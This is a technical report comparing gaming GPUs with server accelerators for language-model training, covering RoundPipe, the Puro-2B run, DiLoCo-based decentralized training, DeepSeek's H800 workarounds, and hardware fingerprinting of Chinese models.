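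*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relied on main memory even more heavily, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 3090, an older gaming card with 24 GB. The card ran at 30 TFLOP/s, about 21 percent of its peak, and at that speed would take 26 years to process 20 tokens per parameter. An A100 without NVLink reached 122 TFLOP/s, 39 percent of its peak, with the same program and model size, partly because its PCIe connection was twice as fast. The single GPU that the paper's subtitle describes as training models with more than 100 billion parameters was a server GPU, an H200 with 1,500 GB of main memory beside it.

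### Eight gaming cards against eight server accelerators

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE*, testing one server with eight RTX 4090s and another with eight A800s. (This Luo is not the one who led the work on RTX 5090s, though both groups are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.) The A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic rate but a slower NVLink.

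In a normal training pipeline, each card keeps the same group of layers throughout. Some groups take longer than others, mainly because the model's output layer is large, so the cards with faster groups have to wait. This waiting, together with the usual delays in filling and draining the pipeline, can waste up to 30 percent of the cards' time in existing systems. The RoundPipe program instead stores all the layers in main memory and sends each group to the next card in turn, which lets the developer divide the model more evenly. In simulations, this cut the waste to under 4.5 percent. Copying layers back and forth adds little time because each card uses a group of layers on many pieces of text before moving on to the next group.

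With RoundPipe, the RTX 4090s reached at least 76 percent of the speed of the best existing software on the A800s, for every model from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gaming server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16. At those prices, training on the gaming cards cost at most 37 percent as much per token.

Part of this advantage comes from better software. RoundPipe also ran on the A800s, at up to 1.47 times the speed of the existing programs. If the full 1.47-fold gain applied to the model on which the gaming cards did worst, the advantage per dollar would fall to about 1.8. All the programs also recomputed intermediate results, which adds about a third to the computing. With 80 GB of memory each, the A800s could probably have avoided some of that work on the smaller models. RoundPipe's fastest mode applies each correction to the model one step late, so that the CPU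 can work on it while the cards continue. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite earlier research that found no harm from this delay.

Luo, Gao and colleagues measured RoundPipe's speed over ten steps of fine-tuning existing models. For the largest model, they trained only a small set of added parameters. The speed per token should be the same when training from scratch with the same settings, but that takes far more tokens. RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of main memory per parameter to train a whole model. A 32-billion-parameter model took at least 650 GB, and a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 8,100 GB, ten times what the server had available. The researchers describe how RoundPipe could work across several servers but did not test this.

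In another comparison, *Asuka-FM* (2026) found that an RTX 4090 trained a small image model almost twice as fast as an A40, a server card from an earlier generation. The A40 also uses graphics memory, so the result is little evidence of how gaming cards compare with chips that use HBM. None of these groups directly compared gaming cards with an H100, an H200 or a Blackwell server chip.

### A complete training run

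Puro-2B is the fullest test, because Luo, Cui and colleagues trained a finished model from scratch and published the hours and costs. They used the design of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with some changes that brought it to about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 700 per parameter. The first phase took 10.4 days on 24 RTX 5090s. An investment firm then provided more computing power, and the second phase took 7.2 days on 96 cards. The researchers put the total cost at $6,891.

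The model averaged 57.8 percent on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Two older Alibaba models of similar size, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 55.1 and 60.7 percent. Luo, Cui and colleagues estimate that training those two on rented H100s would cost $84,000 and $217,000, respectively.

Most of that difference comes from how the model was trained rather than from the choice of card. They estimate that the RTX 5090 was about 2.7 times as cost-efficient as the H200. FP8 arithmetic improved cost efficiency by a factor of 1.34, and a better method of updating the parameters improved it by 1.19. Ordering the training data and averaging late versions of the model together improved it by 2.4. These factors come from separate comparisons, so multiplying them gives only a rough total. All of them except the choice of card could also make training on an H200 cheaper.

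The $6,891 covers only the final run, not failed and exploratory runs, data preparation, evaluation, salaries, CPUs, storage or networking. Researchers commonly exclude experiments when they quote the cost of a training run, but leaving out networking understates the cost more for hardware that needs more servers to do the same work.

Because the links were slow, the team avoided tensor parallelism and placed each pipeline's cards in the same server. In the first phase, each card achieved 238 TFLOP/s, or 73 percent of its peak for the model's mix of FP8 and BF16 arithmetic.

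### From 24 cards to 96

In the second phase, the speed of each card fell by 19 percent, to 192 TFLOP/s. Several things changed at once:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 24 | 96 |
| Copies of the model | 12 | 24 |
| Pipeline stages per copy | 2 | 4 |
| Tokens per step, all cards | 6.3 million | 6.3 million |
| Tokens per step, per card | 262,000 | 66,000 |
| Time per step | 12.9 seconds | 4.05 seconds |
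| Speed per card | 238 TFLOP/s | 192 TFLOP/s |
| Share of mixed-precision peak | 73% | 59% |

With four times as many cards, each step was 3.2 times faster. Perfect scaling would have cut the time per step to about 3.2 seconds, about 0.8 seconds less than the larger cluster took.

The longer pipeline explains part of the loss. Between the first phase and the second, the number of stages doubled, while the number of microbatches each copy of the model processed per step fell from 64 to 32. By the standard formula for a simple pipeline, the share of time the GPUs sit idle rises from 1.5 to 8.6 percent, which adds about 0.25 seconds per step.

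Exchanging gradients explains another part of the lost time. The gradients for 2 billion parameters occupy about 4 GB in BF16, and at the all-reduce speed the team measured across 24 cards, exchanging them takes about 0.4 seconds. It takes roughly as long on 96 cards, because the cards in a server share one network connection, which still has to carry all the gradients. Computing takes only a quarter as long per step, though, so the exchange takes up a larger share of the step. If none of it overlaps with computing, this adds about 0.3 seconds compared with perfect scaling. Both estimates are rough, but together they account for about two-thirds of the lost time. Luo, Cui and colleagues also blame gradient exchange and other work that doesn't shrink as the number of cards grows.

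The drop therefore doesn't measure how much efficiency is lost to slow links. H200s would also lose efficiency if a developer spread the same batch over four times as many of them, though faster links would reduce the loss from gradient exchange. The team had no H200 cluster for comparison, and they didn't test 96 cards with the first phase's two-stage pipeline. 96 cards is not a limit either, because a larger batch would give each card more to do between exchanges. Still, the loss appeared in a modest cluster with a small model and a 400-gigabit network, even after the team had sped up transfers between cards. It added about $1,000 to the cost of the second phase.

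Frontier training needs far more computation than Puro-2B, which took about 1.7 × 10²² operations. The largest run known in 2024, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵, or 3,000 times as many, by an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Completing that run in three months would require about 33,000 RTX 5090s if each kept the speed it had in the group of 96. The cards would probably be slower, because a model of that size would not fit on a few of them and would need the heavier kinds of communication that Puro-2B avoided. Luo, Cui and colleagues say that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for both communication and memory, and they name the card's memory capacity as a likely bottleneck.

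### Transfer limits in Nvidia's software

Luo, Cui and colleagues measured how much the limits in Nvidia's software slow down transfers between gaming cards.

| Measurement | Standard software | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| One card to another, both directions together | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Delay before data arrives | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
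| All-reduce, four cards on one CPU | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce, eight cards in one server | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

Transfers between two cards came close to the physical limit of PCIe, which is 64 GB/s in each direction. The gain was smaller for eight cards than for four, probably because data for the other half of the server had to cross from one CPU to the other. Even without the software limits, the eight-card rate was about 6 percent of the H200's nominal NVLink bandwidth of 450 GB/s in each direction. Removing the limits can slow transfers on computers whose CPUs handle traffic between cards poorly, because going through main memory can be faster.

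The team did not report how fast the model trained with the limits in place, but the network measurements allow an estimate. At the standard 24-card rate, exchanging the gradients would take about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.4. This would add at most 4 percent to the time of each step in the first phase and 12 percent in the second, or less if the cards kept computing during the exchange. For a model this small, the software limits were a modest handicap on 24 cards and a more serious one on 96.

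LLMQ's transfer routines recovered much of the lost speed on four RTX 4090s without removing any of the limits. Those limits would reduce speed more in tensor parallelism.

### How much cheaper gaming cards are

Estimates of the cost advantage differ mainly because researchers price the chips differently. The table uses peak BF16 arithmetic rates, so it leaves out differences in utilization.

| Chips and source of prices | How the chips were priced | Gaming card's arithmetic per dollar, relative to the server chip |
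|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 and H200, Luo, Cui and colleagues | Five years of ownership against public rental | 2.7 times |
| RTX 4090 and H100, Schultheis and Alistarh | Purchase price of each card | 2.5 times |
| RTX 4090 and A800, Luo, Gao and colleagues | Hourly price of eight-card servers | 1.9 times |
| RTX 4090 and H100, Doubleword's *Chasing Cheap Tokens* | Hourly rental for both | 0.7 times |

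The last row comes from a company's blog post about running models rather than training them, and is weak evidence about prices in general. Four RTX 4090s rented for within a cent per hour of one H100, which has 1.5 times their combined peak arithmetic speed. At those prices, the H100 would be cheaper for training even if the links between the 4090s didn't slow training at all.

The figure of 2.7 comes from comparing two different kinds of price. For the RTX 5090, Luo, Cui and colleagues spread the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years, which gave $0.31 per hour. For the H200, they used a public rental price of $4.00 per hour, which also has to cover the rental company's staff, buildings, idle hours and profit. They had no equivalent price for the RTX 5090 because Nvidia's license keeps it off most public rental platforms. They add that some private providers confirmed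 similar rental rates.

The comparison is still the right one for a laboratory choosing between buying gaming cards and renting H200s, and the gaming cards are clearly cheaper. At the same average utilization, training Puro-2B on H200s at $4.00 an hour would have cost about $19,000. Even at 100 percent utilization, which no real run achieves, it would have cost about $12,000.

The advantage is much less certain for a buyer who could own either chip. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Over five years of constant use, $30,000 comes to $0.68 an hour. The H100 has the same arithmetic rate as the H200, so it would match the RTX 5090 in operations per dollar at a total cost of $1.44 an hour. That leaves $0.76 an hour, or about $33,000 over the five years, for electricity and the chip's share of a server. An owned H100 could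 therefore cost no more per operation than the RTX 5090s in this cluster.

This seems to contradict the comparison of purchase prices, which favors the gaming card by a factor of 2.5, but the two comparisons use different costs for the gaming cards. At $0.31 an hour, an RTX 5090 costs about $13,000 over five years, more than six times the $2,000 that Schultheis and Alistarh give for an RTX 4090. The published accounts don't show how much of that amount is electricity and how much is a higher price for the card. A buyer who could get RTX 5090s for close to $2,000 and run them cheaply would still have an advantage.

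Luo, Cui and colleagues found public rental prices for both the RTX PRO 6000 and the H200, so the two can be compared on equal terms. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card with the same die as the RTX 5090, but it rents for $1.89 an hour and does only 8 percent more arithmetic per dollar than the H200. Much of the RTX 5090's advantage therefore comes from the gaming card's low price, and Nvidia could reduce that advantage by charging more.

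Networking would narrow the gap further in a larger cluster. Matching the peak arithmetic of 1,000 H200s takes about 4,700 RTX 5090s, which fill nearly 600 eight-card servers, compared with 125 for the H200s. Each server needs its own CPUs, main memory and network connection, which the price comparison of the RTX 5090 and H200 leaves out.

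## Experiments that train across slow links

Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, which would be far too slow over the internet for a large model. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training DeepSeek-V3 with plain data parallelism, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years. If chips could synchronize once every hundred steps instead, slow links would matter much less, and the gaming card's main handicap might too.

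Researchers have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way, but each site in the largest runs had server accelerators. The runs are good evidence that training can work over slow links between sites, but they are only weak evidence that gaming cards could replace the accelerators within a site.

### How DiLoCo works

Most of these experiments use a method called DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each round has five steps:

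1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for H ordinary steps. Chips inside a group exchange data as usual.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The groups average these differences.
5. Each group applies the average to the starting copy, and the result becomes the starting copy for the next round.

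If θ are the shared parameters at the start of a round and θₘ are group m's parameters after H steps, the average difference across the M groups is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ). Subtracting Δ from θ would average the groups' models. DiLoCo gets better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the new one.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model and shared their changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of text and computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The conventional run was probably a weaker baseline than it could have been, because it used a batch eight times the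 normal size, and later research found that very large batches hurt conventional training more than DiLoCo.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the traffic further. In this method, groups exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send each number in 4 bits. Conventional training of a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens exchanged 441 terabytes between groups. The streaming method exchanged 1.1 terabytes, 400 times less, and produced an equally good model. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending shorter numbers reduced it by another factor of four. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, the groups could spend 95 percent of their time computing with a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while conventional training would need about 300.

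DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Each group of chips still has to hold a whole copy, and the chips within it exchange as much data as before. DeepSeek-V3 fits in one GB300 rack but would need 27 servers of eight RTX 5090s each, and those 216 cards would have to communicate at every training step.

### The cost in quality

The longer the groups train apart, the more their models diverge and the less well averaging works. The drop in quality depends mostly on the number of groups and the size of the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this drop with 30 steps between exchanges. They tuned both DiLoCo and conventional training for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for larger ones. The table gives the prediction error, or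 loss, relative to conventional training, so negative numbers favor DiLoCo.

| Parameters | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

With one group there is nothing to average, and the small gain comes from the extra momentum.

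Loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so making up a 1.1 percent difference takes about a quarter more computation, according to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to conventional training. Epoch AI estimates a larger increase, a factor of 1.5 for going from one group to eight, apparently because it compares eight groups with one-group DiLoCo, which does better than conventional training. If the same trend continued to 10,000 groups, training would need six times the computation, but this is little more than a guess because nobody has tested anything close to that many groups.

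DiLoCo could also help inside a single data center because it works well with larger batches, and batch size limits how many chips a developer can keep busy. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the formulas of Charles and colleagues give a best batch size with eight groups that is about 4.5 times that for conventional training.

### The largest runs between sites

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware at each site | Links between sites | Time spent computing |
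|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 8 H100s, at up to 14 sites | Internet | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 8 B200s, at up to 20 sites at once | Internet, 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down | 94.5% |
| Google's 12B test (2026) | 12 billion | Not given | TPUs, in 8 groups across 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gb/s | Nearly all |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. Each round took about 38 minutes of training and 8 minutes of communication. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an Alibaba model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation. The slow links therefore seem to have done little harm to quality.

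*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join, with payment through a blockchain. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with about 17 active at a time on average. The sites synchronized every 30 steps. To reduce traffic, each site sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits, and kept the remainder to add to later rounds. This made the exchange 146 times smaller than sending every change in 32 bits. In each round, the sites trained for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds.

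Those 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. Each value that a site sends takes 14 bits, including 12 for its position, so a full update is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other sites at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The reported time fits much better if each of a site's eight GPUs had that much bandwidth, in which case each site needed several gigabits per second, far more than a typical home connection provides.

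The finished model did about as well as two models that other developers had trained in ordinary clusters. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 for the 65-billion-parameter K2. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B and 82.9 for K2. The other two models were trained on more text, and all three used different data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of slow links. LLaMA-2-70B was also well behind the frontier by 2026. Another internet run, Psyche Consilience, used a different method to train a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens. That model scored only 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

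Google researchers later removed the need for groups to wait for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each group sends its parameter changes to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back updated parameters while the groups keep training. With eight groups and a 9-billion-parameter model, average scores were 68.0 percent on text and 55.3 percent on images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 percent for conventional training.

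In the 12-billion-parameter test, the groups used TPUs, Google's server accelerators. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth between the sites. The more useful finding is that the exchange took less time than one training step, so the groups could keep training without waiting for it.

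The method also tolerates failures better. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training, even when it could continue without the broken chips. A cluster of gaming cards would benefit too, because it would have more chips. Ordinary DiLoCo has to wait if one group is slow or drops out. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) addresses this by letting groups average only approximately, and tests the approach on models of up to about a billion parameters.

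### What the fast links inside each site did

Covenant-72B's developers sharded the model across the GPUs at each site, which is why it matters that these were server accelerators. By a rough calculation, each GPU had to receive about 6 bytes per parameter, or 432 GB, in every 40-second training step. This takes about half a second over Blackwell's NVLink, which carries 900 GB/s in each direction.

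Replacing one site's B200s would take at least 23 RTX 5090s, in three servers, just to match their memory. At the speeds the Puro-2B team measured between 24 cards in three servers, receiving 432 GB would take 22 seconds with the modified drivers and 49 seconds with standard ones, which is longer than the step itself. The cards could compute during part of that time, but to keep up with the B200s, all 24 would have to run at about 85 percent of their peak BF16 speed. A site with gaming cards could probably have taken part only by training more slowly or processing less text per round.

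### Gaming cards as separate nodes

A single gaming card can join a DiLoCo run if the whole model fits in its memory. An RTX 5090 can hold at most 3.2 billion parameters in ordinary training, but DiLoCo also needs the shared starting copy of the model and its momentum. If the card stores everything in 32-bit numbers, the total is 20 bytes per parameter, and the limit falls to 1.6 billion. The streaming version avoids most of the increase in GPU memory use by keeping the extra data in the computer's main memory and fetching a few layers at a time.

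For larger models, participants have to hold different layers and pass results along a pipeline. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralized training, trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way, and then one of 7.5 billion with a network of volunteers. Of the large experiments, these come closest to training on scattered gaming cards, because no participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Epoch AI, which describes both runs, notes that the approach lets consumer GPUs join but does not break down the hardware the volunteers used.

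The approach depends on heavy compression. Suppose eight RTX 5090s in different homes each hold one-eighth of an 8-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096. At 120 TFLOP/s, each card could process 20,000 tokens per second. For each token, it has to send results to the next card and gradients to the previous one, about 16 kilobytes in total. A 60-megabit-per-second upload link can carry that for only about 460 tokens per second, so it is more than 40 times too slow. Pluralis compresses the traffic by up to 100 times, which would be enough. Even then, the eight cards would need 19 months to process a trillion tokens. A faster run would need many such chains that synchronize with each other.

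Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical barrier prevents training over internet links, although they are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data center. Pluralis has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the physics partly supports it. As a model gets wider, the traffic between layers grows in proportion to the width and the computing grows with its square, so slow links hold back larger models less.

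Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, is better suited to scattered hardware. Most participants only have to run the model to produce answers, and a smaller group of chips updates the parameters. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. The scattered nodes did four times as much computing as the training nodes. Three RTX 5090s have enough memory to run a 32-billion-parameter model in BF16, but training all of its parameters would take more than ten. Prime Intellect used a centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, the model's larger successor.

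### How far training over the internet could grow

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

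Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to stop this growth soon. It calculated that sending fewer and shorter numbers would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 to be trained over similar links, and Covenant-72B came close, at 7.2 times the size. Assembling enough chips is harder, and Epoch AI estimated what might be possible from two other kinds of network. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the runs behind the leading models of 2023 and 2024. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI chips would allow about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier run in 2025. Epoch AI concluded that training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably would not reach the frontier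 this decade.

Even the lower end of that range may be too high. Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, was already running at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so it would grow less than threefold by matching Folding@home. Growth may also be slowing. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 took about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

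A company that can afford a frontier run also has little economic reason to train over a scattered network, because it can build a data center that uses its chips more efficiently. Epoch AI counts AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. These chips might sometimes be idle, but using them over the internet would not make gaming cards a substitute for server accelerators.

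Large developers have a different reason to connect distant sites: there may be no single place with enough electric power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen data centers thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

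## What leading models were trained on

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom, on two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network didn't fit on one card, so they put half of it on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. The cards could read and write each other's memory directly, which Nvidia's driver now prevents on gaming cards.

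No developer has reported training a frontier language model on gaming cards, and no outside investigator has found a case. Puro-2B, the fullest documented attempt, used 96 cards and about 1/3,000 as much computation as the largest training run known in 2024.

The lack of a known case would be stronger evidence if developers disclosed more. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a 2026 audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models, found no public sign of which chips were used to train more than 40 percent of them. A company that had filled a data center with gaming cards would also have a reason to keep quiet, because Nvidia's license forbids using them there. But a frontier run would take tens of thousands of cards, and a purchase that large would be hard to hide.

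### Clusters that developers have described

Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. It used tensor parallelism among the eight GPUs in each server and a 16-stage pipeline between servers, which is close to the layout one would choose using the communication formulas. xAI said it used Colossus, a cluster of about 200,000 Nvidia server accelerators, for the reinforcement learning stage of Grok 4 in 2025. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data center.

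Frontier models can be trained without Nvidia's chips. Google trains on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. TPUs and Trainium chips are also server accelerators, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and fast direct links between chips. Google and Amazon designed them from scratch and had no gaming GPU business to protect, yet they included both of these features, which Nvidia leaves out of its gaming cards.

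Chinese developers have had more reason than anyone to try other hardware, because US export rules limit which accelerators they can buy, but most have still used foreign server chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* covers 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 percent of which were trained on Western hardware.

### The H800

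Nvidia's chips for China come close to an experiment on which parts of a server accelerator matter. After US rules limited link speed in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which match the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but have a slower NVLink. When the rules changed a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which has the fast links but lacks most of the arithmetic speed.

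| Chip | Peak BF16 (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 | 80 GB HBM | 2 TB/s | NVLink, 400 GB/s |
| H800 | 989.5 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB HBM | 4 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 209.5 | 32 GB GDDR | 1.8 TB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s |

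DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how its engineers worked around the H800's slower NVLink connections between GPUs. The paper presents each server's eight 400-gigabit-per-second network adapters, one for each GPU, as compensation, but Nvidia's own H100 servers have the same number. Nvidia had also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic performance, but AI training doesn't use that format, so NVLink was the main difference between DeepSeek's cluster and an ordinary one.

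The first consequence was that DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism in training. For eight chips and V3's width of 7,168, the tensor-parallel formula gives a ratio of communication time to computing time of 0.48 on the H100 and 1.07 on the H800. If communication and computing did not overlap at all, the H100 would spend 68 percent of its time computing and the H800 48 percent. DeepSeek still sometimes uses tensor parallelism to run the finished model, because it shortens the wait for each token.

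Without tensor parallelism, each GPU had to hold whole experts and whole attention blocks, so the engineers cut memory use wherever they could. They divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages of 128 GPUs each. Within a stage, they spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, four to a GPU. ZeRO-1, a form of data parallelism, split the training method's running averages among the copies of the model so that no GPU had to store them all.

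This arrangement moves the heavy traffic from NVLink to the network. If each token crossed the network separately for each of its eight experts, communication would take about 2.5 times as long as computing. DeepSeek therefore limited V3's router to choosing experts in at most four servers per token. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs. With four network transfers instead of eight, communication would take about 1.3 times as long as computing, while DeepSeek reports a ratio of roughly one to one.

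To avoid idle time, the chip has to keep computing while the remaining traffic travels, so DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe that overlaps the two. It pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another. While one microbatch uses the tensor cores, the other's tokens travel to or from their experts.

On an H800, the GPU's own streaming multiprocessors have to manage transfers between the network and NVLink. To hide the traffic, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the chip's 132 multiprocessors, or 15 percent, for this task. The export rules had not reduced the H800's arithmetic rate, but this left fewer multiprocessors for computation.

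DeepSeek's requests to chip makers follow from these workarounds. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* asks for a separate processor to handle communication, so that the streaming multiprocessors can go back to computing. It also asks for the scale-up links and the scale-out network to appear to software as one network, so programmers wouldn't have to route tokens through one and then the other. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* repeats both requests. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks partly remove the problem in another way, because a group of 64 GPUs can keep its expert traffic off the scale-out network.

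DeepSeek trained V3 quickly by ordinary standards, processing 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. At six operations for each of the 37 billion parameters that a token uses, that is about 340 TFLOP/s per chip. Nvidia's engineers later measured 368 TFLOP/s per chip with the same model on H100s. The two figures come from different software and count operations slightly differently, and DeepSeek's software might have run faster still on H100s. Even so, DeepSeek came close to Nvidia's result using chips with less than half the usual NVLink speed.

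The H800's NVLink, though slowed, is still fast compared with anything on a gaming card, so DeepSeek's use of the H800 does not show that fast links matter less than the formulas suggest or that gaming cards would do. It carries 200 GB/s in each direction, about three times the nominal speed of the RTX 5090's PCIe connection and more than 13 times what eight of those cards achieved in an all-reduce with standard drivers. DeepSeek's design depends more on the network between servers, and each RTX 5090 in the Puro-2B cluster had an eighth of the H800's network bandwidth. If each token were still limited to four servers, communication would take about 2.1 times as long as computing even at nominal speed, which is too long for any schedule to hide. A faster network would lower the ratio, but matching the computing power of 2,048 H800s would take about 9,700 cards in 1,200 servers, each with its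 own set of adapters.

### The H20

The H20 is the opposite case, with only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic throughput but more memory and the full NVLink speed. By the same formula, its tensor-parallel ratio is about 0.07, so the links almost never slow it down.

Indirect evidence in Tencent's published code suggests that it trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. The model was competitive when it came out in late 2024. It has 389 billion parameters, of which each token uses 52 billion, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens. That training would take two months on about 5,700 H20s running at half their peak speed, or on about 1,200 H800s running at the speed DeepSeek reached.

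Tencent apparently chose H20s for Hunyuan-Large, even though the RTX 4090, a gaming card already on sale, has a slightly higher peak arithmetic rate. The RTX 5090, released after Hunyuan-Large, has 1.4 times the H20's rate. If arithmetic per dollar decided what developers buy, a company limited to H20s would have had reason to consider gaming cards, so Tencent's apparent choice suggests that it valued HBM and NVLink more than arithmetic. However, its options were limited, because US rules also restricted sales of the strongest gaming cards to China, and Nvidia's license would have barred them from a data center anyway.

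### Evidence in the models' own numbers

Some Chinese developers have since moved, without announcing it, to chips that US rules bar Nvidia from selling in China without a license. The best public evidence is Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, an analysis published in November 2026 by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small nonprofit.

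The method relies on the random starting values that software gives a model before training begins. A generator produces these values in a fixed sequence from a single number, called the seed, so they aren't truly random. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, divides this work among many threads, or parallel workers, on the GPU. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If there are 40 workers, the same three numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who can recover both the seed and the spacing can therefore work out how many workers there were.

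The number of workers used for a large block of values depends on the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has 132 active streaming multiprocessors, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each multiprocessor runs up to 2,048 threads, which gives 270,336 workers on Hopper, 303,104 on the B200 and B300, and 311,296 on the GB200 and GB300.

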